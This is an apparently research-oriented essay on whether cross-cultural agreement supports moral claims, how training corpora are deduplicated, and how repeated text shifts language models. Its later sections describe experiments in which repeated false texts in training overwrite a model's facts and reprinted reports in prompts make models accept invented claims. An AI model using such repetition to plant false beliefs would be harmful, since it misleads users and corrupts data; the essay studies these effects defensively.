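Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours (and injuries), being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

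They used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographers' descriptions of hundreds of societies. To reduce Galton's problem, they used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. In each society, at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had stayed for more than a year. The team collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 sources, and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft because it showed dominance.

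The team found approval of an average of 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society, and found approval of fair division in only nine of the 60 societies. Thin records probably explain some of the gaps, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show approval of more behaviours.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive classifies under ethics. They then used the earlier hand coding to predict from the word counts whether a value was present.

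| Value | 60 societies, hand coding | Same 60, machine reading | 196 more societies, machine reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (machine reading adds generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The machine reading is much cruder. It flagged 579 paragraphs from the original 60 societies for family values, but the human coders agreed on only 110. It also can't distinguish approval from condemnation, because a paragraph that condemns helping one's family uses much the same words as one that recommends it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors are similar in both groups of societies, so the true frequencies are probably similar too. That is plausible, but it doesn't test whether approval is universal,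 because the method would count a society that condemned a value as holding it.

When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and another that Pashtun adults encourage children to steal. Two ethnographers of the Navajo disagreed about whether a person who receives help has a duty to repay it. Alfano and colleagues think such cases mostly show values competing with one another.

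The larger study also controls less for common descent. The archive's compilers had chosen the sample of 60 to limit this problem, and adding the rest of the archive probably brought back many closely related societies. Alfano and colleagues compared eight regions and nine ways of making a living and found only small differences, but they didn't adjust for shared ancestry. One would expect small regional differences whether societies everywhere had found the same solutions to the same problems or had all inherited the same values.

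The 60 societies that agree it is good to help one's family may not have reached that view independently. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not completely solve Galton's problem, and they recommend newer statistical methods for a larger sample. But those methods estimate the influence of ancestry from how much more related societies resemble each other than unrelated ones do, and there is no difference to measure if every society gives the same answer. A single origin, before human populations separated, could leave the same record as 60 separate discoveries. Even an average correlation of 0.05 between the societies' errors would reduce the 60 societies to an effective number of about 15, and nobody knows what the correlation is.

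The records may also depend on each other. The archive defines its ethics heading with examples of virtues (loyalty, courage and filial piety) and breaches (cowardice and flouting kinship obligations). An indexer following this definition might more readily file a paragraph praising courage under that heading than one praising running away. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment, lists further problems with ethnographic databases, including systematic gaps in the data and an unrepresentative choice of societies.

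Common descent matters less if the survey is used only to describe what people think. John Locke claimed that almost every moral rule was held in contempt by some society. For these seven values, the 60 societies are good evidence against him, regardless of where the values came from.

Inherited agreement would still be some evidence that the values are correct. Values this old would have survived in hunting bands, villages and kingdoms, among people who had many chances to abandon them. Their survival suggests that they benefit the people who keep them, but it is evidence of their correctness only if wrong values would have been more likely to disappear. The philosopher David Wong, in a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, warns that a behaviour may become common through accidents of circumstance that don't justify it even as a way of promoting cooperation.

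### One scripture in many languages

Alfano and colleagues mention a passage in Matthew's Gospel where Jesus says that he has come to set a man against his father and a daughter against her mother. A program that counts family words could misclassify this as praise of the family. The Bible also commands people to honour their parents. According to *Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics* (2018), the Bible is available in 2,530 languages. *Relationship of the language distance to English ability of a country* (2022) adds that translators have mostly worked "sense-for-sense", so the meaning stays much the same in almost every language.

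*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, indicates how much of the available text can be scripture. Its developers counted the documents from the main Bible and Wikipedia sites. These sites supplied more than half the documents in 1,320 of the corpus's 1,868 combinations of language and script, or about 70%. Most of this was Bible content, but the combined count doesn't show how many languages got more than half their documents from Bible sites alone. The developers also counted the Jehovah's Witnesses' site as a Bible site, although it carries articles on many other subjects. The 70% figure counts languages equally, so it is little guide to the share of scripture in a corpus that is mostly English.

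For some languages, Bible translations make up nearly all the available text. *First Attempt at Building Parallel Corpora for Machine Translation* (2023) uses text from a Bible site for 13 languages of Northeast India and reports that an extensive search found no other public text in them. One of them, Karbi, has about 2.5 million speakers. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) describes a collection in Tangkhul, another language of the region, in which stories and conversation begin only at row 31,095, after the Bible verses.

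Suppose a researcher wants to stop English from dominating a count of moral views, and so gives every language one vote on whether people should honour their parents. The count might show agreement in more than a thousand languages, much of it from translations of the same sentence in Exodus. Software can match these translations by their shared chapter and verse numbers, but it can't trace a newspaper column to the verse if the columnist grew up hearing it and never quotes it.

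A defender of the count could reply that communities choose which parts of their scriptures to read aloud and which to explain away, so a teaching that remains in use has the endorsement of people living now. This reply has some merit. Deuteronomy also says that parents may have a stubborn and rebellious son stoned to death. The rabbis of the Talmud kept the duty to honour parents but attached so many conditions to the stoning law that, in one opinion recorded there, no such case had ever occurred or ever would. Wong gives a Confucian example. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness rather than their fathers when the two conflict.

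How much support this adds depends on how likely a community would have been to drop or reinterpret a teaching if it were wrong. Suppose, using invented percentages, that communities keep 95% of their sound teachings and 80% of their unsound ones because people revere both. Learning that a community has kept a teaching then multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If ten communities each decide separately to keep it, the odds rise by a factor of about 5.6, only slightly more than the factor of 5 from one independent person who is right five times in six. Ten separate decisions is a generous assumption because many congregations take their interpretations from the same seminaries.

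The reply is weakest in some of the languages where scripture makes up most of the text. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) points out that religious organisations translate their texts into such languages to spread their message, and that the speakers may mostly follow a different religion. In that case, the translation reflects the organisation's beliefs. Elsewhere, much the same text may well reflect local belief. Most people in Nagaland are Christians, for example, so Bibles in Ao and Angami, two languages of the state, presumably reflect something of what their readers believe.

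### An error that many traditions shared

For most of recorded history, educated people in many societies wrote about slavery as a normal institution. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Leviticus allows the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring nations, and the Letter to the Ephesians tells slaves to obey their masters. In a corpus of everything written about slavery before 1700, a large majority of authors would probably favour permitting it. These authors lived centuries apart and mostly had not copied one another, but almost everyone now thinks they were wrong.

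In the 1840s, many white ministers in the American South defended slavery with the same biblical passages. They also had similar schooling, lived under the same laws and served congregations that depended on slaveholders' money. Many Northern ministers read the same Bible and condemned slavery. The Methodists and Baptists split over the question in 1844 and 1845, largely along regional lines. Since both sides revered the same text, self-interest probably explains much of the agreement within each region.

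People who share an interest can agree about what is fair without any contact. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on Curry and colleagues, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another before they divided the earnings. The players who had done more work thought it fairer to pay in proportion to work, while those who had done less thought equal shares fairer.

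Neither remedy for Galton's problem would have exposed the error about slavery. The Akan of West Africa and the Tlingit of the Pacific Northwest both kept slaves, and both are in the sample of 60 distantly related societies. Wherever slavery existed, the people who profited from it had a reason to call it legitimate. Adjusting for language and distance removes similarities that come from ancestry and contact, but people who share neither can still have similar interests.

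People can agree on a general rule and still share a terrible mistake about what it covers. The hand coders found approval of respect for property in 90% of the societies, more than for any other value. Curry and colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and their examples of what people owned include "each other". A slaveholder who called it theft to help someone escape was appealing to this widely shared value.

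A shared interest can weaken the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose a moral claim starts at even odds, and there is a one in ten chance that a shared interest has led every writer to the wrong answer and a nine in ten chance that every writer is correct. Their unanimous support then raises the odds to 9 to 1 in the claim's favor, whether there are ten writers or ten million.

Views that run against their holders' interests are harder to explain away. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina and became abolitionists, which few who knew their background would have predicted. Enslaved people had an obvious interest in condemning slavery, but they also knew it from experience, and very few could publish. Counting passages would have given both kinds of writer very little weight.

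## How copied text is found and removed

A copied passage usually keeps some of the original's words, so software can find many copies without knowing who wrote them. People who share a tradition, by contrast, can agree without sharing any wording. Developers remove copies mainly to save computing time and to keep models from reciting their training text. Removing copies also changes how often each moral statement appears. The size of that change depends on which passages the software identifies as copies and how many copies it leaves in.

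Ten billion pages form about 50 billion billion pairs, so no program can compare them all. Each of the usual methods avoids most of the comparisons in a different way and misses different copies.

### Identical text

The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code and different texts almost never do, so software can find copies by looking for repeated codes.

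Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, applied this method to well-known corpora. More than 60% of the 210.6 million documents in The Pile, an English corpus, had exactly the same text as another document, as did about half of those in RedPajama. The Pile's builders caused much of the duplication in that corpus by including some sources more than once. A moral essay in one of those sources would appear several times because the builders liked the source, even if nobody had reposted the essay.

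In *Olmo 3*, exact matching alone removed about two-thirds of the filtered web pages before the developers tried more elaborate methods. But exact matching misses near-copies, because changing a single comma gives a page a new hash code. The builders of RealNews, a corpus of news articles, had hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, so a copy with a new opening line could still get through. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that 13.63% of RealNews articles were still near-duplicates. In another news collection, it found two items that were identical except that one began with the name of a town in New York and the other with "(AP)", for the Associated Press.

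Lee and colleagues also searched for passages repeated across pages that otherwise differ. Their software joins the whole corpus into one long string and takes every suffix of it, meaning the text from each position to the end. It sorts these suffixes alphabetically into a suffix array. If the same paragraph about filial duty appears on two websites, the suffixes that start with it sit next to each other, so one pass through the array finds the repeat.

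They counted a repeat only if it ran for at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They reasoned that people seldom express an idea identically unless one copied the other or both quoted the same source. Shared quotation is common in moral writing, where two essayists who have never read each other may quote the same psalm. The search removed 19.4% of the tokens in RealNews and 7.18% of those in C4, a web corpus whose builders had already removed repeated paragraphs. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4.

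Sorting every ending of a very large corpus takes so much memory that developers usually split the corpus into parts and search each part separately. *Olmo 3* used 56 parts. If pages are assigned to parts at random, two pages that share a paragraph have a 1 in 56 chance of being in the same part. The search would miss about 98% of the paragraphs that occur exactly twice, but catch many of those that occur thousands of times.

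### Nearly identical pages

MinHash, a method from 1997, finds whole pages that are almost the same. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, often five words long. The Jaccard similarity of two pages, s, is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number that occur on at least one of them.

"Adult children must support their elderly parents" contains three five-word shingles. Changing "elderly" to "ageing" leaves only one of them intact, so the two versions share one of five distinct shingles, and s is 0.2. A one-word change lowers s less in a longer text. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word essay gives an s of 0.98, but changing every tenth word brings it down to about 0.34, although a reader would recognise the essay at once.

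To estimate s quickly, the software assigns every possible shingle a random-looking number and records the lowest number on each page. Each shingle on the two pages is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The pages record the same number only if that shingle is on both, which happens with probability s. The software repeats this with 64 different numberings to give each page a signature of 64 numbers. The share of positions where the two signatures match estimates s.

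Comparing the signatures of every pair would still take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing solves this by dividing each signature into b bands of r numbers. The software examines a pair only if the two pages agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability s^r and fail to with probability 1 − s^r, so they fail in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the software examines the pair is therefore:

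1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 16 bands of 4 numbers, this chance is about 0.12 for two pages with a similarity of 0.3. It rises to 0.89 at 0.6 and is nearly 1 at 0.8. Longer bands make chance matches rarer, and more bands give a pair more opportunities to match. The software can reject false alarms by comparing the matched pairs directly, but it does not compare the other pairs.

Developers choose very different settings. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers, and *FineWeb2* used 14 bands of 8. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, used 8 bands of 8. The formula gives these chances of examining a pair:

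| Settings | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bands of 4 | 0.12 | 0.89 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 14 bands of 8 (*FineWeb2*) | under 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |
| 8 bands of 8 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | under 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The Polish project defined a duplicate as a pair with a similarity of at least 0.8, but its settings would miss about 23% of pairs that only just qualify. Some of these pairs might still be grouped through a third copy that resembles both texts. The essay with every tenth word changed has a 19% chance of being detected with the settings in the top row and less than a 1% chance with any of the others.

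A low duplication rate may mean only that the detector was strict. Removing near-duplicates from the Polish corpus took out 418 of 298,102 documents, but *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that the method can't link a clean transcription of a book to a machine-read scan of an old edition, because the two share too few exact word sequences. Moral classics tend to survive in multiple editions like these.

Jaccard similarity is also low when a short text sits inside a long one. A 500-word essay and a 10,000-word anthology that reprints it have a similarity of only about 0.05, although the anthology contains the whole essay. In a separate check after deduplication, about 6% of a sample of 2,944 Polish documents had at least half their content elsewhere in the corpus.

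After finding matching pairs, the software joins them into copy clusters. Most of the clusters that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were single pairs, but one contained 250,933 pages. Much of the near-duplicate text came from computer templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their dates and destinations. It is easy to dismiss such pages as noise, but harder to decide how to interpret a news article or opinion column that hundreds of editors chose to print, or that one owner printed in hundreds of places.

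### Copying in the news

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how often news outlets carry the same text because they were concerned that language models treat reprints as independent confirmation. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles by 6,877 outlets from a collection covering 2017 to 2019. They then used MinHash on the first 2,000 characters of each article to find pairs from different outlets with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6.

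The detector linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9% of the sample, to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection. If an article had only one copy elsewhere in the collection, there was about a 72% chance that the sample left it out. The linked articles formed 12,243 clusters. Most contained two outlets, and 165 contained more than ten.

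Linking pairs into clusters could join articles that have little in common, if A resembles B and B resembles C but A doesn't resemble C. This was rare. In clusters of three or more articles, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one.

They also examined 150 of the detected pairs to see why the text matched:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
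| Same owner sharing content among its titles | 40 |
| Licensed material, such as syndicated columns | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs (70 detected and 30 for comparison) without seeing the drafts, and they agreed on every pair about whether one article depended on the other or on a common source. All 27 errors came from standard text such as login notices. Running the detector after deleting lines that appeared in at least 20 articles removed most of these errors, but also lost seven genuine matches.

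In about a third of the genuine cases, both publications had the same owner. If a newspaper group prints a column against assisted dying in 40 local papers, the copies may reflect one decision. Editors who buy an agency story decide separately, but mostly based on whether their readers will find it interesting. Neither kind of repetition shows that people agreed with the text. The study did not cover bloggers who repost essays.

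Metales and colleagues tested the detector on copies they made from 200 articles. When they edited the articles as a newspaper might, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%, the detector found 92% of the copies. They also asked three language models to reword the articles while keeping every fact, and the detector found none of these 600 rewrites. For rewrites by one model, phi4, the median similarity to the original was 0.04, so low that locality-sensitive hashing would almost never select the pair for comparison.

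Even a detector that catches 92% of copies has a 57% chance of missing at least one out of ten, if its misses are independent. Each missed copy looks like a new source. But misses may cluster. When the researchers had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times and used a better detector, at least one rewrite escaped for 15% of the articles. Independent misses at the same rate would have given 46%, but some articles were harder to recognise than others.

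### The same meaning in other words

Semantic duplicates are passages that have the same meaning but differ in wording or language. Developers find them by using a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning as a direction in space. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. The software usually sorts pages into broad groups first and compares only pages within a group.

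In *ManufactuBERT* (2025), MinHash and embedding comparison together removed about 80% of the documents from a collection of web pages about manufacturing. The amount removed depends heavily on the similarity threshold developers set. *CuraWeb* (2026) notes that pipelines often delete pages above a fixed similarity such as 0.95, although the same score can mean very different degrees of resemblance in different embedding models. Its own method adds up penalties from several close matches before it discards a page.

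*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how often similar texts are semantic duplicates, using 128,408 pairs of texts involving programming problems. Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, and the rate rose almost steadily above that. For moral text, readers would need to set a separate threshold by judging whether pairs of essays make the same claim.

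Independent news reports of the same event can closely resemble copies in meaning. Metales and colleagues compared rewrites of news articles with independent reports of the same events by other journalists. Depending on the embedding model, the median similarity to the original articles was 0.89 to 0.98 for the rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for the independent reports. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of a set of comparison articles, the embedding models detected between 46% and 75% of the rewrites produced by the language model phi4.

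A different test worked better. It measures the share of names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article that are missing from the earlier one, and flags the later article as a copy if that share is below 40%. An independent reporter usually finds another witness or number, while a model that rewrites an article mostly keeps the details it was given. The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites by the three models and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to add invented details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites, down from 91%.

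The test did much worse on human copying. Among 63 pairs of articles in which journalists had worked from the same agency story, press release or other source, it flagged only 17%, because the journalists had added their own details. It would also work poorly on moral arguments, which may contain no names or figures. The test treats an article with nothing to extract as having no new details, so it flags the article as a copy of any earlier one it resembles. If two people separately wrote similar articles saying that it is cruel to abandon one's parents, the test would flag the later article as a copy.

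Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, looked for similar pages in an educational web corpus that had already been deduplicated. They embedded about 190 million pages and drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million. For each sampled page, they found the most similar other page in the sample. Larger samples naturally contain closer matches, and similarity rose as a simple formula predicted for samples of up to about a million pages. It rose much faster beyond ten million pages.

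They plotted the share of pages with a neighbour above various similarity thresholds but did not give a total for the remaining semantic duplicates. Any total would depend on the threshold, and some of the neighbours are presumably pages by people who independently said the same thing. The result does show that a researcher who audited a sample of a million pages and extrapolated to a much larger corpus would underestimate how much near-repetition it contains.

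Kazdan and colleagues also offer a way to estimate how many distinct meanings a corpus contains. Suppose a fraction q of N sampled pages have at least one other page in the sample with the same meaning. If no meaning is especially common, the number of distinct meanings is about:

(N − 1)/(−ln(1 − q))

For example, if 10% of 10,000 sampled pages had such a partner, the corpus would contain about 95,000 distinct meanings. The formula performed well when the researchers tested it on collections in which pages repeated exactly. It has a limitation for moral text, where some meanings are very common. More importantly, it counts meanings rather than sources, so the 240 people in the invented example who separately wrote "yes" might count only once.

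### What removal costs

Repeated text sometimes identifies the author. Lee and colleagues warn that cutting repeated passages could remove the attribution but leave the content. Suppose a church website contains 200 sermons by one preacher, each ending with the same paragraph about him. If the software keeps only one copy of that paragraph, 199 of the sermons become anonymous, and anyone who later counts sources might take them for the work of 199 other people.

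Cutting duplicated passages can also damage an argument. A critic may quote a long paragraph from an essay in order to refute it. If the software deletes the paragraph from the critic's page, the page no longer shows what the critic is refuting. If it deletes the paragraph from the essay instead, the essay loses its argument, which survives only as a quotation in the critic's refutation.

Software that removes whole duplicate pages must choose which copy to keep. During its MinHash step, *Olmo 3* kept the version the crawler had visited most recently. That version may be a repost, so an essay could be kept under the wrong name. The Polish project kept the longest version, which is sensible for damaged scans but could favour a copy surrounded by advertisements. Keeping the earliest version would be better for tracing sources, if the dates were reliable.

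Developers also worry that removing too much makes models worse. After deduplication, Lee and colleagues' models predicted new text at least as well as before. FineWeb, a later English corpus, provides some evidence of harm. Its developers removed near-duplicate pages within each snapshot of the web but not between snapshots, so the corpus still contains many duplicates, *ManufactuBERT* reports. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb's developers also tried keeping only one copy of each repeated line in the entire corpus. Several versions of this did worse than the corpus deduplicated snapshot by snapshot.

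That comparison both removes lines instead of pages and searches all the snapshots instead of one, so it doesn't show that removing whole pages across snapshots is harmful. Later projects have removed duplicate pages across snapshots. *Olmo 3* did so across its entire pool. *FineWeb2* did so within each language and recorded the size of every cluster so that its developers could later experiment with repeating some pages. Searching each language separately doesn't remove translations, so a commandment could survive once in each of a thousand languages.

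Removing copies only within each snapshot can leave one copy per snapshot of a page that stays online unchanged, which would be up to 104 copies in a collection as large as the one behind *Olmo 3*. A page that was deleted might appear only once. A count of moral views then partly measures how long each page stayed online and how often the crawler returned to it.

### How many copies to keep

Once the copies are found, someone still has to decide how many to keep. Keeping every passage in a cluster treats each copy as if someone had written it independently. This would be reasonable for counting how many people hold a view, if every copy came from a different person who agreed with it. But when the passages are used as evidence of which answer is right, keeping them all repeats the mistake of counting Chad's copied exam answer as a second opinion.

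Keeping only one copy of a passage assumes that the other copies add no evidence for its argument. That is correct if people copied it blindly, but if some readers checked the argument before reposting it, their support is lost. Keeping one copy also treats an essay that two people reposted the same as one that two million did, which is a serious loss if the aim is to find out how many people hold a view.

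Between these extremes, developers can keep a number of passages that grows slowly with the size of the cluster, such as its square root. They would then keep 10 passages from a cluster of 100 copies and 100 from a cluster of 10,000. This treats repetition as weak evidence of endorsement, with each new copy adding less than the one before. That seems plausible for reposts, since people may share an essay later on more because it is famous than because they judge it to be right. But nothing in the text shows that the square root is the right function, and a company could still gain influence by publishing enough copies.

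Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate pages from a body of text and then counted how often each sentence still occurred, treating sentences as the same if they differed only in the numbers they contained. Sentences that occurred only once made up 42.9% of the remaining text by length, and those that occurred more than 20 times made up 16.7%. The most frequent repeats were mostly menus, licences, advertisements and automatic messages. Passages with only a few copies were more varied and included quotations and reposted articles.

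Their rule starts from an accident of dividing a corpus into N parts at random. Suppose the software keeps a copy only if no other copy falls into the same part. With C copies in total, each one survives with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1), so the expected number of survivors is:

C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With N = 100, a passage with 10 copies keeps about 9 of them and a passage with 100 copies keeps about 37. But a passage with 400 copies keeps only about 7, and a passage with 1,000 will probably disappear. Wang and colleagues base an explicit rule on this curve, and developers choose N to control how much the rule removes. The rule also cuts long passages more than short ones, since people can easily write the same short phrase without copying. Models trained on the resulting text did better overall than models trained using the other methods they compared.

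This rule would be a peculiar way to measure endorsement, because a few copies of a passage count as a sign that it is worth keeping and a great many as a sign that it is junk. That is sensible for cookie notices, but the Golden Rule is also extremely common. A developer who wants a useful model can accept losing some good passages this way, but someone counting moral views would be removing the most popular ones.

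The invented example of 1,000 passages about elderly parents can illustrate the effect of the simpler rules. Suppose the software finds every copied passage, and the 400 copies for "no" form four clusters of 100 and the 60 for "yes" form three clusters of 20. Suppose also that the 200 machine-written pages differ enough in wording that the software links none of them.

| Rule | "No" passages | "Yes" passages | Share for "no" |
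|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Keep the square root, rounded down | 340 | 252 | 57% |
| Keep one copy | 304 | 243 | 56% |
| Count separate origins | 105 | 243 | 30% |

Keeping one copy removes 453 passages and lowers the share for "no" from 70% to 56%, so "no" is still the majority answer. If the software also missed 8% of the copies, as the news detector did with edited reprints, the totals would be about 336 to 248, and "no" would have 58%. Choosing between one copy and the square root makes even less difference. "No" stays ahead because the 200 machine-written pages count as 200 sources when they should count as one at most.

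Comparing embeddings might catch those pages. But a threshold loose enough to merge 200 differently worded pages that all say "no" could also merge many of the 240 "yes" answers that people wrote separately. In the extreme case, one passage would remain on each side, and the data would no longer show that one answer had more independent support.

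## How language models respond to repetition

Copies that survive deduplication can reach a language model both in training and later, when a chatbot searches the web and adds what it finds to the model's prompt (the text it responds to). A careful reader who already had the original would give a copy little weight. Researchers have tested whether models do the same, though much more directly for copies in the prompt than for copies in training data.

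### Repetition in training

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. If it gave the actual next token probability q, the loss at that point is −log q, which is small when q is close to 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total loss over the corpus.

Suppose all 1,000 invented passages about elderly parents begin with the same question and then answer "yes" or "no". If the model gives "no" a probability of q, its total loss on the answers is:

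−700 log q − 300 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q, the probability the model gives to "no", is 0.7, the share of passages that say "no". Counting each separate origin once would have given at most 0.3. The loss has no term for who wrote a passage or whether the author had read the others, so each copy counts as much as an original.

This is correct as a prediction. If one company keeps reposting the same essay, "no" is the best guess about what the next page on the subject will say. But it is a mistake to read the 70% as evidence about the duty, or as the share of people who reject it. Actual training is more complicated than the example. Passages appear in different contexts, so a model can learn that an answer is common on one kind of site and rare on another, and post-training changes the answers again.

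Rewording a copy may not weaken its effect much. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 web texts and altered each in several ways, for instance by dropping 5% of the words, capitalising every other letter, or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They calculated each version's gradient, which gives the direction in which training on it would adjust the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of some altered texts were no closer to the original's than those of unrelated English texts were. In more capable models, the gradients of a text and its altered versions were more alike. If deduplication leaves translations of a commandment in a thousand languages, they may affect a capable model much as one sentence repeated a thousand times would.

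Kazdan and colleagues use this result to estimate the effective number of documents in training:

n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents the model trains on, and K is the number of distinct meanings they express, assuming all are equally common. ρ is the share of the variation between gradients that comes from meaning rather than wording, and it rises as models become more capable. This is the general formula for the effective number of sources, with an average correlation of ρ/K because two random documents share a meaning with probability 1/K.

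With a million documents, 100,000 meanings and a ρ of 0.2, the effective number of documents is about 333,000. For a more capable model with a ρ of 0.8, it falls to about 111,000. If some meanings are more common than others, K becomes 1 divided by the chance that two random documents share a meaning. For example, if one document in ten repeats the same commandment and all the rest differ, K is only about 100.

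The formula measures how little variety the copies add to training, not how far they move the model, so it doesn't show that capable models give copies less weight. Similar gradients move the model further than dissimilar ones. Two equal adjustments in the same direction combine into one twice as large as either, compared with about 1.4 times as large if they are at right angles. The adjustments shrink as the model learns to predict a passage, and once it gives the next word a probability of 99%, training on that word again has almost no effect. This is because the word has become predictable, so the same passage from an independent writer would have just as little effect.

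Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, studied exact repeats. In each run, 90% of the training text was new and the other 10% repeated text from a smaller pool. They varied the size of the pool while holding the total amount of training fixed, so a smaller pool meant more repeats.

The models predicted unseen text worst when the number of repeats was intermediate. The largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at somewhere between 100 and 155 repeats, where it only matched a model trained without repeats on two-thirds of the computing power. Smaller models did worst at higher numbers of repeats, about 1,400 for one with 34 million parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity memorises repeated text using capacity it would otherwise use for general patterns. A tiny pool presumably takes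 little capacity to memorise, while a large pool repeated a few times is almost as useful as new text.

This is a good reason for developers to remove copies, but it doesn't show whether a model came to endorse the repeated text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, address that question more directly. They took pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on texts about 52 simple facts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The texts presented both versions in the styles of news, encyclopedias, forums, academic writing and social media.

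When 10% of the texts were false, the models favoured the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when 90% or all of them were. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The answers often stayed the same for a long period and then changed suddenly. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

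All the false texts about a given fact repeated the same invented error, so they were in effect rewordings of a single source. The experiment shows that repetition can overwrite what a model has learned, but it can't show whether copies count for less than separate sources, because Churina and colleagues didn't train comparison models on the same number of false texts by independent writers. Nothing in the loss function suggests that copies would count for less.

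### Copies in the prompt

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat several copies of a news report as confirmation. They made up facts about invented people so that the models had no relevant knowledge. Each model acted as a judge, reading one or more reports of a claim from invented outlets and then answering "true" or "false". The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

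| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
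| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten identical reports, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. Adding two reprints to a single report greatly increased acceptance by the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any claim after one report, and the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to be statistically significant. The forced choice between "true" and "false" doesn't explain the effect. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it chose that answer for about two-thirds of the claims after one report, but called 96% of them true after three copies.

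The smaller models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, Metales and colleagues mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. Prompt length didn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of claims, but Llama 3.2 fell to 40%. Perhaps ten identical texts look suspicious. Both phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted fewer claims when three identical reports were attributed to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, which would normally write their own stories.

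A model isn't necessarily wrong to become somewhat more confident after three reprints, since some of the editors may have checked the story. A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, which is more revealing.

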